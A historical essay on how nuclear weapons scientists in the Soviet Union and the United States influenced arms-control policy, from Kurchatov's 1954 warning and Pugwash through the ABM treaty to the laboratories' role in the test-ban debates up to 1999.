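Soviet weapons scientists who disagreed with their government could usually take their objections only to the leaders of the Communist Party, who decided whether anyone else would read them, whereas Bethe could go to a magazine or a congressional hearing. From 1954 several of these Soviet scientists warned the Party's leaders about nuclear war or nuclear testing while continuing to run the weapons programme. In 1957 other Soviet scientists, chosen by the Party, began meeting Western colleagues at the Pugwash conferences to discuss arms control in private. Those meetings may have helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

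### A warning under other people's names

In late March 1954 Igor Kurchatov and three other leaders of the Soviet bomb project finished an article on the danger of atomic war. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok describe it in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994). Fallout from the recent American Bravo test had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote that one such bomb could destroy every house within 10 to 15 kilometres, that defence was practically impossible, and that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could end all life on Earth. The last estimate was far too pessimistic, but anyone who accepted it could hardly keep believing the Party's doctrine that socialism would win a future war.

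The four scientists also used the article to attack American policy. In December 1953 Eisenhower had proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which the nuclear powers would contribute material to an international pool for peaceful use. The scientists objected that power stations could also make plutonium for bombs, and they asked for a complete ban on the military use of atomic energy.

Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister in charge of the weapons programme, had helped to write the article. On 1 April he sent it to Nikita Khrushchev, the Party's First Secretary, and suggested publishing it under the names of scientists "well known abroad and not related to our field". His candidates included Abram Ioffe, although Ioffe had sat on the bomb project's technical council. Foreign readers would therefore not have known that the designers of the Soviet bomb had written the warning, although their authorship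 was the most persuasive thing about it.

Khrushchev or Molotov, or both, apparently vetoed publication. Molotov still used the text's arguments about power stations in the formal Soviet rejection of Atoms for Peace that spring.

The prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, had already said in a speech on 12 March that a war fought with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". Smirnov and Zubok think the physicists had probably told him what they were writing. That is possible, but the physicists did not finish their article for another two weeks, and news of the evacuations after Bravo had broken the day before he spoke. Molotov replied that a communist should talk about destroying the bourgeoisie, not civilisation. Malenkov had to retract the remark in April and lost his post the following February.

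Khrushchev, who had joined in the attack on Malenkov, soon took much the same view. In 1956 he had the Party drop its thesis that a new world war was inevitable. Smirnov and Zubok give the bomb designers, above all Kurchatov, a critical role in this change. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway offers another explanation. Khrushchev recalled that he could not sleep after officials first briefed him on nuclear weapons and showed him a film, around September 1953. He therefore had reason to be frightened months before the article reached him, and his criticism of Malenkov may have been mostly a way to remove a rival.

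### Sakharov's objections to testing

Early in 1957 Kurchatov suggested that Andrei Sakharov write about the so-called clean bomb, which gets most of its energy from fusion and leaves less fallout. Sakharov found that it was still dangerous, because any large nuclear explosion in the air produces radioactive carbon that lasts for thousands of years. He assumed that even a tiny dose of radiation carries some risk. He added up that risk for everyone who would live during the next several thousand years and estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere could eventually kill up to 10,000 people.

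Khrushchev personally approved Sakharov's articles on the subject in June 1958. The articles suited him because the Soviet Union had announced in March that it would stop testing, while the Americans were in the middle of a large series of tests. Khrushchev resumed Soviet tests at the end of September, a decision Sakharov thought politically and morally wrong.

In July 1961, Khrushchev told a meeting of weapons scientists that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing, which both sides had paused for nearly three years. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would help the Americans improve their weapons and would damage the disarmament talks. Three years earlier, Khrushchev had been happy to let Sakharov write about politics for foreign readers. This time, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, he rebuked Sakharov at dinner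 for half an hour or more. "Leave politics to us," he said, and told Sakharov to make his bombs and test them.

Sakharov then directed the design of the most powerful bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested on 30 October 1961. The full design would have released about 100 megatons, but he halved the yield to reduce the harm. By his 1958 estimate, even 50 megatons could kill as many as 500,000 people over the coming millennia.

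The following year, two Soviet laboratories produced warheads of nearly identical power. Sakharov offered to cancel his own laboratory's test so that only one would go off. The minister, Yefim Slavsky, insisted on both, and secretly brought the second test forward by several hours to stop Sakharov from interfering. Sakharov put his head on his desk and wept, and later wrote that the day had taught him that "you can't sit on two chairs at once".

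He still stayed in weapons work for another six years, and his position brought him one success. In 1963 he used his connections to bring the leadership a colleague's proposal for a test ban that exempted underground tests. The governments agreed to such a ban that summer.

### What could the West have known?

Western governments had little chance to respond to any of this. The 1954 article stayed in the Central Committee's files until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Malenkov's speech and his retraction appeared in Soviet newspapers, so American analysts could tell that Soviet leaders disagreed about nuclear war, but they could not have known that the country's bomb designers had taken a side. Sakharov's note to Khrushchev and his attempt to stop the duplicate test were private.

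The Soviet government published Sakharov's popular article of 1958 in several languages, in magazines for foreign readers. Hardly anyone abroad noticed it, according to sakharov.space. An American official would naturally have read such a magazine as propaganda, and Khrushchev had approved the text as propaganda, but Sakharov also meant what he wrote. Because his weapons work was a state secret, very few readers could have known that he designed hydrogen bombs and had something to lose by criticising their tests.

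The Soviet government had been reading digests of American scientists' arguments since 1945, and it knew much more about the American dissenters than the American government knew about the Soviet ones.

### How Pugwash worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto asking scientists from both sides to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Einstein had signed it shortly before his death. Russell had sent a draft to Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the physicist who had advised the Soviet delegation at the 1946 United Nations talks on atomic energy. With the approval of the Party leadership, Skobeltsyn replied that he wanted a meeting to edit the text. That meeting never took place, and no Soviet scientist signed.

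Twenty-two scientists attended the first conference, in July 1957, in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, an American industrialist friendly to the Soviet Union, paid for it. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, became the organisation's secretary-general. Everyone was supposed to attend as an individual, not as a government spokesman.

Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* uses the Soviet Pugwash delegation's own files to show how Moscow managed it. The Party's top body approved the members. Their leader, Aleksandr Topchiev, was a chemist who had joined the Party in 1932 and handled much of the Academy of Sciences' dealings with the leadership. Vladimir Pavlichenko came as his translator and monitored the meetings for the KGB. The delegates went to the second conference, in 1958, with twelve pages of instructions that told them to press for an end to nuclear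 testing and remind the others of Sputnik. In 1959 their orders were to "dismantle the unjustified objections" that the Americans and British were raising about underground tests, although Bethe was then finding that some of those objections were correct.

The Soviet delegates also had to report home, and their reports differ sharply from their public statements. The official statement on the 1960 conference in Moscow called the discussions cordial and constructive. The delegates' internal account said the Americans had made accusations throughout, and named the biochemist Paul Doty as a troublemaker. Neither version is reliable because, as Lüscher explains, the delegates had to show the Party that they had defended its line and show their foreign colleagues that they had some influence over it. When Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev at the 1958 conference in Austria, some Western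 scientists took it as proof that the Soviet group merely repeated its government's views. Topchiev told his superiors he had persuaded those scientists that the telegram showed how much the government listened to scientists.

Victor Weisskopf, a Los Alamos veteran who had advised Bethe against the hydrogen bomb, agreed that the Soviet delegates always spoke for their government. He thought this made them useful, because what he told them would reach people in power. In 1958, for example, Szilard suggested a small private meeting between American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev, supported by Kurchatov and Slavsky, took the idea to Khrushchev, and the leadership approved it within weeks. The first meeting took place in 1960 and led to a regular forum, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group.

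Weapons experience was valuable at Pugwash because someone who had worked on bombs or missiles could follow a technical argument, and officials who depended on his expertise were more likely to hear what he had learned. The Soviet group at the 1960 Moscow conference included Anatoly Aleksandrov, Kurchatov's successor as head of the Institute of Atomic Energy, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Jerome Wiesner, an American delegate to early conferences, became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961 and later wrote that his Soviet contacts had been very important in his efforts for a test ban. Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) add in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a review of the history of Pugwash, that some American delegates stayed close to the White House partly to improve their standing with foreigners.

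Moscow did not let its active bomb designers attend Pugwash conferences, however. It kept Sakharov away because of his secret work, and he first attended one in 1988. Western scientists therefore met Soviet colleagues who could reach Khrushchev, but not Sakharov, who had argued with him in person. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes letters from 1975 and 1982 in which Sakharov criticised Soviet science diplomacy and the limits of the Pugwash dialogue.

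### Suspicion in both capitals

Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Central Committee in 1957 that scientists greatly influenced public opinion and that the Party should exploit their movement against testing. Officials quickly collected 198 scientists' signatures for a Soviet test-ban proposal and gathered more than 2,000 scientists and scholars in Moscow to support it. Western critics were right that the Soviet government was using Pugwash for propaganda.

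In 1961 a Senate subcommittee under Thomas Dodd published a report claiming that Western scientists at the Pugwash conferences had "not been able to compete with their Communist counterparts". Rubinson, in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"*, points out that Dodd's evidence was favourable coverage in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*, which shows only that the left liked Pugwash. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser and a veteran of Los Alamos, was polite when Eugene Rabinowitch came to promote the conferences in 1960, but said he was "not at all sure" of their value.

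During the hearings on the 1963 treaty, conservative senators complained that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960, when they spoke of a test ban while their country was planning new explosions. The charge assumes that the scientists knew about the plans, but Khrushchev did not tell even his weapons designers until July 1961. The scientists may well have described their government's policy honestly, as far as they knew it, before Khrushchev changed it. Whether or not they lied, an American who relied on them would have been misled.

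Soviet hard-liners, for their part, complained that Pugwash served Western imperialism. But the propaganda helped make the contacts possible. The Party would probably not have sent senior scientists abroad to argue with Americans year after year without expecting some political benefit. Once they were there, it could not fully control what they heard.

### How missile defence can drive an arms race

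By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and the United States was considering one of its own. Many American scientists thought such systems could do harm, and they had to explain why, because shooting down an incoming missile sounds harmless.

Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack if 200 of its warheads are sure to reach their targets. Its rival then builds a defence that might stop half of them, so the first country needs 400. If it fears the defence could stop three-quarters, it needs 800. Nobody can test a defence against a real attack, and missiles take years to build, so cautious planners will assume that the other side's system works well. If the defence stops only a tenth of the 800 warheads, 720 will get through, and the country that built the defence is in much more danger than before.

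Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. Imagine that each side has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, and a defence that can stop 100 warheads. Against a full attack the defence makes little difference, since 900 warheads would still arrive. But if one side struck first and destroyed 900 of the other's missiles, its defence might stop the 100 that were left. Each side would have a reason to strike first, and would know that the other had the same reason. (Defences around missile silos are less troubling, because they protect a country's ability to retaliate.)

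Events soon supplied an example. American officials justified putting several warheads on each missile partly as a way to overwhelm the Soviet defences.

The argument only works for someone who accepts that both countries should remain vulnerable to destruction, which Soviet delegates at first did not. In 1959 Szilard sent Khrushchev a conference paper on how a stable balance of nuclear threats might work. Topchiev forwarded it to the Central Committee, commenting that Szilard was proposing "a cynical price list of cities liable for mutual annihilation". He advised against printing the paper because a Soviet editor would have had to attack it and so offend a useful contact.

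### Garwin and Bethe go to the public

Richard Garwin had as much experience building weapons as anyone in the American debate. In 1951, aged 23, he turned Teller and Ulam's ideas into the design for Mike, the first full thermonuclear device. He remained a consultant to Los Alamos for decades and advised several presidents on military technology.

In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a limited defence against the few missiles that China might soon have. Garwin and Bethe criticised the plan in *Scientific American* the following March. They explained that an attacker could release light balloons along with each warhead. Space has no air to slow the balloons, so they would travel beside the warhead, and radar could not easily distinguish them from it. Clouds of fine metal wire would make the warhead even harder to identify. The attacker could also explode a warhead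 high above the defences, which would strip electrons from the air and prevent radar signals from passing through it for some minutes.

All these methods were much cheaper than the system they would defeat, and Garwin and Bethe thought China could manage them. They also expected a light system to create pressure for a heavier one, which the Soviet Union would answer with more missiles.

A Soviet engineer could learn from Garwin and Bethe's article without trusting them, because he could check the physics himself. This gave it an advantage over most appeals for restraint, which require the reader to judge the speaker's motives. It also helped that Garwin and Bethe were criticising an American weapon in front of American voters, who could put pressure on Congress. Sakharov cited the article that same year for its explanation of why no country could stop a massive missile attack.

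### From Udaipur to the treaty

At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann told Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet delegates were sceptical. Soviet military planners still hoped to strike first if they saw an attack coming, which made a defence against any missiles the Americans had left attractive.

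The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have changed his mind within the year. Two Americans who met him before and after a series of informal meetings remembered him as much more sympathetic by the end of 1964, though accounts of his views differ. These smaller meetings probably mattered more than the conferences because the Americans could answer objections over several days and return to them months later.

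He had no power to change policy, and the Soviet government still held its old position in June 1967, when President Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson had Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, explain why both countries should limit missile defences. Kosygin replied angrily that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem.

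The next month Sakharov wrote to the Party leadership urging it to accept the American proposal. He also asked permission to publish an article on the subject in a Soviet newspaper, so that American scientists who opposed missile defence could use it at home. The leadership refused. In 1968 he put his views on missile defence into a long essay on peace and intellectual freedom, which circulated privately in Moscow and appeared in *The New York Times* that July. Until then he had argued with the leadership from inside. The essay gave foreigners their first chance to read him and know who he was. The authorities removed him from secret work.

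Other Soviet scientists were more careful and kept their positions. At a 1967 Pugwash conference, one leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. The disagreement attracted the leadership's attention. Soviet officials sat in on a meeting of the Soviet-American study group that December.

In the summer of 1968 the Soviet government agreed to negotiate, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. By then it was at least as eager as the US government to restrict missile defences. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 agreement cut this to one site per country.

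### Did the scientists make the difference?

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the fullest case that scientists influenced Soviet policy on the missile-defence treaty. He argues that American scientists persuaded their Soviet colleagues, who had personal and institutional links to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the officials handling arms control, and that these leaders later defended the treaty in the scientists' terms. The political scientist Emanuel Adler made a broader version of the argument in 1992. He held that a community of American scientists and strategists had developed the theory of arms control, won over their own government, and then passed the ideas to the Soviet Union, so that the two sides came to the talks with some shared assumptions.

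There is good evidence that Soviet scientists rejected the American view in 1964 and that some of them came to share it. The account is weaker on what happened after they went home, because almost no record survives of what they told the leaders. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), a set of interview notes, records that Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. He later described a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, as particularly valuable. But Millionshchikov was asking the government to go on supporting Pugwash, so he had good reason to describe its influence generously.

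Soviet leaders could also have heard the argument elsewhere. McNamara put it to Kosygin in person, American negotiators repeated it, and Soviet specialists read American journals. When Soviet diplomats began to speak of stability, they may only have been using language they knew the Americans would like.

Other explanations for Soviet acceptance of the treaty do not involve scientists. The Moscow system was expensive and not very good, and the Soviet Union installed only 64 of the 128 launchers it planned. If Soviet leaders had concluded that missile defence would not work, they gave up little by limiting it. They also had reason to fear that American engineers would do better. Nixon's version of Sentinel, called Safeguard, survived a Senate challenge by a single vote in August 1969, and a treaty was the surest way to stop it from growing.

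The changing missile balance explains the timing of the treaty better than Pugwash does. After the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leaders decided to match the American arsenal. Holloway says in his Atomic Heritage Foundation interview that they thought the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals. The Soviet Union was still well behind when Kosygin spoke at Glassboro, but by 1970 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States, and an agreement would confirm its new status. The scientists had been making the same argument since 1964 without visible effect on policy.

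Parity made the Soviet leaders willing to negotiate, but it does not fully explain why they agreed to limit defences. They could have asked to limit bombers or submarines and kept their defences, which Kosygin had called moral only two years before the talks began. Somebody had to convince them that both sides should restrict defences. If senior Soviet advisers still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, then scientists who could explain the danger in Russian, to leaders who knew and respected them, may have been decisive. If the advisers had already given up on it, the scientists supplied a respectable reason for an easy decision. The surviving evidence does not settle which was true. It is safest to say that the scientists improved the odds of a treaty that other pressures had already made attractive.

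The treaty did less to slow the arms race than Garwin, Bethe and their colleagues had hoped. Neither country had been close to a defence that could stop a full attack. The Soviet warhead stockpile continued to grow quickly after 1972, and the United States kept adding warheads to its missiles, although the treaty had removed one of the main arguments for doing so.

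## The weapons laboratories and the nuclear test ban, 1977 to 2026

Bethe and Garwin could criticise American weapons policy partly because they earned their living elsewhere, at Cornell University and IBM. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore ran laboratories that mainly designed warheads, and presidents wanted their opinion whenever a complete test ban seemed possible. The 1963 treaty had left underground testing legal, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited each test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. President Carter wanted to end all testing and raised the subject with Moscow soon after he took office in 1977.

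The Soviet government made several concessions. *Low Threshold Test Ban* (1987) reports that, after years of refusing, it agreed in principle to unmanned seismic stations on its territory. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) recounts that Brezhnev also offered to suspend "peaceful" nuclear explosions for engineering projects, and that his negotiators came to accept a treaty of indefinite duration. Much of the remaining resistance was in Washington. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* noted that the American debate had moved from whether Soviet cheating could be detected to whether American warheads would stay reliable.

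### The directors see Carter

On 2 May 1978 senior officials met at the White House to discuss the ban. General David Jones, for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed it partly because the laboratory directors had said they could not maintain enough confidence in the warheads without testing. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* records that Jones admitted the directors had been thinking of an indefinite treaty. Carter soon retreated to a five-year ban, and the directors complained that nobody had consulted them about that either.

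James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, took Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore to see Carter on 15 June, and they talked for almost two hours. *The View from San Diego*, an interview by Mulkin published three years later, quotes Agnew as having no doubt that "Roger and I turned Carter around". Agnew cited the number of enemies they had made as evidence.

The declassified record supports a more modest claim, that the directors helped to weaken Carter's proposal but did not end the negotiations. Carter had already given up the indefinite treaty before they met him, though their opinion had reached him through the Joint Chiefs. Three days before the meeting, Schlesinger was arguing that the choice between a three-year and a five-year treaty would matter most to the laboratories, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee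 Meeting*. After the directors' visit, the American position shrank to a three-year ban that allowed small nuclear experiments. But in September Carter still wanted to conclude the ban, alongside a treaty on long-range missiles.

### Would old warheads still work?

Warheads contain plutonium, chemical explosive and many other materials that can corrode or change with age, so inspectors regularly take some apart to check for problems. The directors worried that engineers would eventually have to replace important parts, or whole warheads, and could not be sure without a nuclear test that the replacements would work.

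Three veterans of Los Alamos disagreed in a letter to Carter dated 15 August 1978 and printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Public Interest Report*. Garwin drafted the letter and signed it with Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director from 1945 to 1970, and Carson Mark, the former head of its theoretical division. Bethe endorsed it. The three wrote that inspectors had almost never found a problem that required a nuclear test to solve. They said engineers could rebuild the faulty part exactly as before, make a small change after expert review, or substitute a design that had already passed its tests. But engineers could not keep improving warheads without testing them. The signers had enjoyed that work and thought it useful, but believed the laboratories should give it up under a ban.

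Much of the disagreement was about the laboratories' purpose. A ban looked manageable if their job was to keep existing warheads working, but if they were meant to supply new warheads for new missiles, it would stop much of their work whatever happened to the old ones.

Two physicists at Livermore, Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt, also disputed the official position. In February 1982 Kidder asked an advisory committee at the University of California, which managed both laboratories, to examine the reliability question as a technical matter. The university refused after months of prodding. DeWitt described the episode in *Debate on a comprehensive* (*Physics Today*, 1983) while still on Livermore's staff. He argued that the laboratories had produced efficient but delicate designs because they had never taken the prospect of a ban seriously, and that their designers were clever enough to make sturdier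 ones if they had to.

In 1987, six members of Congress asked Batzel to let Kidder carry out his study. Batzel agreed and commissioned a reply from the laboratory's leaders. The two reports appeared that October and examined the same history. Of the warhead designs that had entered service since 1958, fourteen had later needed nuclear tests. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, pointed out that this was a third of all designs, and that tests had revealed three-quarters of the problems. Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, concluded that those cases had little bearing on the warheads in service in 1987, and that the country could rebuild them without nuclear tests if it prepared properly.

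Miller and his co-authors had two stronger arguments. The first was that the people who judged whether a repair was safe had learned their judgement from tests, and that this expertise might begin to fade in as little as three to five years. The second was that two recent warheads, one of them a rebuilt version of an older weapon, had produced smaller explosions than experienced designers predicted, and nobody could explain why.

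A 2002 National Academies study weakened the case for testing old warheads. It found that nearly all the annual "stockpile confidence" tests had used newly made warheads, so they had mostly checked manufacturing and revealed little about ageing. But Miller and his colleagues were worried about manufacturing, since a country that cannot test will eventually have to rebuild its warheads. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reported that the laboratories had found and resolved significant problems during the previous decade, and that a reliable stockpile could be maintained without testing. Kidder's conclusion has therefore held up better than the laboratory's, although the government spent heavily to preserve the expertise that Miller feared it would lose.

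DeWitt's charge about delicate designs was only partly fair. The university's committee eventually investigated, and Kiernan reports in *Weapons Researchers* that it found no evidence that scientists had designed weapons to need constant testing in order to block a ban. The Defense Department ranked small size and low weight near the top of its requirements and did not list ease of rebuilding until 1982. The designers could have produced delicate warheads simply by meeting these requirements.

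### From Livermore to the negotiating table

Herbert York, who had defended the GAC's advice on the hydrogen bomb, became the chief American negotiator for Carter's test ban in 1979. Ernest Lawrence had chosen him, at age 30, to run the new laboratory at Livermore in 1952. York left for the Pentagon in 1958 and oversaw all its research until 1961. In a 1964 article in *Scientific American*, York and Jerome Wiesner argued that both superpowers were gaining military power while losing security, and that no technical invention would solve this problem. York had reached this view after years of seeing more weapons proposals than almost anyone else.

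York was very well qualified to negotiate the treaty, having founded one of the laboratories that now opposed it. But Schlesinger, the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories had helped to narrow his instructions, and his Soviet counterparts had seen the Americans cut the treaty's proposed duration from indefinite to three years. Burr quotes York's judgement that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, "all was lost". President Reagan formally ended the American pursuit of the treaty in July 1982.

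### How the designers saw themselves

Agnew told Mulkin that laboratory scientists had credibility in Washington because everyone knew they had nothing personal to gain. DeWitt disagreed. Livermore employed more than 7,000 people and was asking for $584 million for the coming year, and DeWitt wrote that the employees' livelihoods were tied to continued weapons work. He quoted General William Hoover, the official in charge of the weapons programme, describing it to Congress as a corporation of about 35,000 people with a "product line". Designers could have a strong interest in continued weapons work even if they made no money from a particular warhead.

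The designers may still have been sincere. DeWitt himself wrote that many of his colleagues believed their bombs existed so that nobody would use them. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson made the fullest study of this belief in *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had campaigned against nuclear weapons before moving to Livermore in the late 1980s, and expected to find people suppressing their doubts. Instead he met churchgoers and liberals as well as conservatives, and some had opposed the Vietnam War. Some had turned down jobs on conventional weapons because armies actually used those to kill people.

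Gusterson argued that recruits learned this outlook gradually, by joining a community where deterrence was common sense. Secrecy helped, because a designer could not discuss the details of his work with his family or his priest. A nuclear test was also a kind of initiation. A young physicist spent months or years preparing a device while senior colleagues watched, and a successful explosion gave him standing among them and reassured him that people could control such weapons. On this account, a test ban threatened the designers' jobs and also the way they trained and learned to trust one another. Miller and his colleagues made much the same point in technical language when they wrote about continuity of experience.

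Security rules kept Gusterson out of the classified work, so he relied on what people told him in their homes, at church and around town. He could show how designers made sense of their lives, but not how they behaved when a particular treaty was under consideration. In his essay *At Peace With The Bomb*, DeWitt rejected the caricature of designers as little boys with toys, but he also described them going to Washington to sell new ideas and returning with contracts, which a designer could do while believing that his weapons kept the peace.

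### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined. His administration doubted that anyone could verify a ban and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. Some people at the laboratories did not support the accusation. DeWitt quotes Michael May, a senior figure and former director at Livermore, as writing that classified studies had found no evidence of cheating.

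A private group moved faster than the government. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July, American university seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk. Soviet officials had resisted foreign instruments for most of the previous thirty years, so admitting them was significant in itself. The seismologists could measure background noise and how well the local rock carried vibrations, both of which affected whether a network could detect a small secret explosion.

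The visitors could not record Soviet nuclear explosions, however. There were none during the moratorium, and when testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet authorities made them switch off their instruments for each test. The project showed that Moscow would let outsiders in when it suited Soviet policy, but not that the Soviet military would let them measure a nuclear test.

### Each side measures the other's bomb

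In 1988 the governments arranged that. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the 1974 treaty had been stuck in the Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The two countries also disagreed about how to measure an explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Soviet officials wanted to use distant seismometers, while the Americans wanted to place a cable in a shaft near the bomb.

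The American method worked by timing the shock wave. Engineers drilled a second hole roughly ten metres from the bomb's and ran an electrical cable down it. When the bomb went off, the shock wave crushed the cable, steadily shortening it. Instruments on the surface sent rapid pulses down the cable and timed their reflections from the crushed end. Analysts could then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock and the properties of the rock.

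The seismic method was less intrusive, but it required knowledge of the local geology. The rock under Semipalatinsk transmits vibrations better than the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb registers roughly 0.35 magnitude units higher at distant stations. In a common formula, seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, so an analyst who ignored the difference in geology would mistake a 130-kiloton Soviet explosion for one of about 380 kilotons. This error was largely why legal Soviet tests had looked like violations.

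In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded a bomb of between 100 and 150 kilotons while the other's scientists measured it at the site. The Americans fired theirs in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets fired theirs at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides also recorded the explosions on seismometers. The experiment showed that foreign teams could take close measurements without learning the design of the bomb, and it gave seismologists a Soviet explosion whose yield the Americans had measured themselves. The two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990.

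Weapons designers were useful partners in this work because they knew how a nuclear explosion behaves at close range and which measurements would reveal secrets. A Soviet designer could also judge whether an American had good technical reasons for requesting a cable. But they were helping to verify a treaty that their laboratories could accept. A cable beside the bomb works only when the tester announces the explosion and admits foreign observers, so it could not detect secret tests under a complete ban. The seismologists of 1986 had been working on detecting such tests, which was harder and threatened the laboratories much more.

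The contacts continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another's sites, including Russian cities that had been missing from public maps. Their scientists later ran joint physics experiments. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, von Hippel (2019) credits Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's first Secretary of Energy, with launching a programme in which American laboratories helped Russian ones to guard their nuclear materials. The programme depended on skills that only weapons workers had, and it suited both governments, which did not want plutonium to disappear in the post-Soviet confusion.

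Personal ties achieved less when a government had already made its decision. In September 1993 von Hippel, a physicist then working in the White House, learned that China was preparing a test. He knew Hu Side, the head of the Chinese weapons laboratory, from arms control seminars, and wrote to him through an intermediary to urge him not to go ahead, but China tested on 5 October.

### Funding for not testing

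In October 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear testing for nine months and required it to end by September 1996 if other countries had stopped too. The law allowed up to 15 more tests to address specific safety and reliability problems. In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary for all 15, with six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain.

O'Leary knew little about warheads and called a meeting to hear the arguments. Kidder, now retired, attended at von Hippel's suggestion, and both men questioned the technical case for each test. The physicist Sidney Drell supported a ban but thought the government should allow the tests so that the directors would back the treaty when it reached the Senate.

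O'Leary was not persuaded that the tests were necessary. Al Narath ran Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Von Hippel recalls that Narath then offered to agree with her if she gave the laboratories "as much funding for not testing" as they had been receiving for testing. Clinton extended the moratorium that July. The offer grew into the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which maintains warheads through inspection, computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Its most expensive early project was a $3.5 billion laser facility at Livermore, a laboratory that some officials had considered redundant after the Cold War.

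The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* notes that the Joint Chiefs had set similar conditions for supporting the earlier treaty in 1963, namely an aggressive testing programme and well-maintained laboratories. Critics at the Los Alamos Study Group calculated in the late 1990s that stewardship cost $4.5 billion a year, more than average annual spending during the Cold War. Von Hippel thinks it unfair to blame stewardship for all the later growth in the weapons budget. Still, a foreign observer would have seen the Americans give up testing while spending more on their weapons laboratories, and might reasonably have wondered what they were preparing.

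### What Hecker would and would not say

Clinton still had to decide in 1995 whether the treaty would permit very small nuclear tests. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos, recalls that most of the officials and directors at a conference that spring wanted to keep tests with yields of up to a few hundred tons. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then asked him whether the laboratories absolutely had to test to keep the existing warheads safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not say testing was essential, but could not promise that the warheads would stay reliable without it. He believes that Shalikashvili would have recommended testing if the answer had been a plain yes.

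In August Clinton chose a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He promised strong support for stewardship, and the government required the laboratory directors to report each year on whether they still had confidence in every type of warhead. If they lost that confidence, the president could withdraw from the treaty. This arrangement let the directors raise the alarm regularly and gave Washington a reason to keep their laboratories well funded.

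Hecker agreed to support Clinton's decision but insisted that officials not describe him as an advocate of the treaty. He thought a director should keep his views on world politics apart from his technical advice, because a president could hear the case for arms control from many people but could hear from only three directors that the warheads were failing. Some opponents of the treaty said he had sold out by not taking Agnew's line. He also had an institutional reason to accept the bargain. He feared that a laboratory allowed only an occasional test would be reduced to routine servicing, and he thought a well-funded research programme would attract able scientists. His technical judgement is therefore hard to separate from the interests of Los Alamos, though nothing in his account suggests that he gave Shalikashvili a dishonest answer.

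### The Senate says no

Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48; approval required 67 votes. Garwin complains in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and US National Security* that, after two years without committee action, the treaty's opponents brought it to a vote within 11 days.

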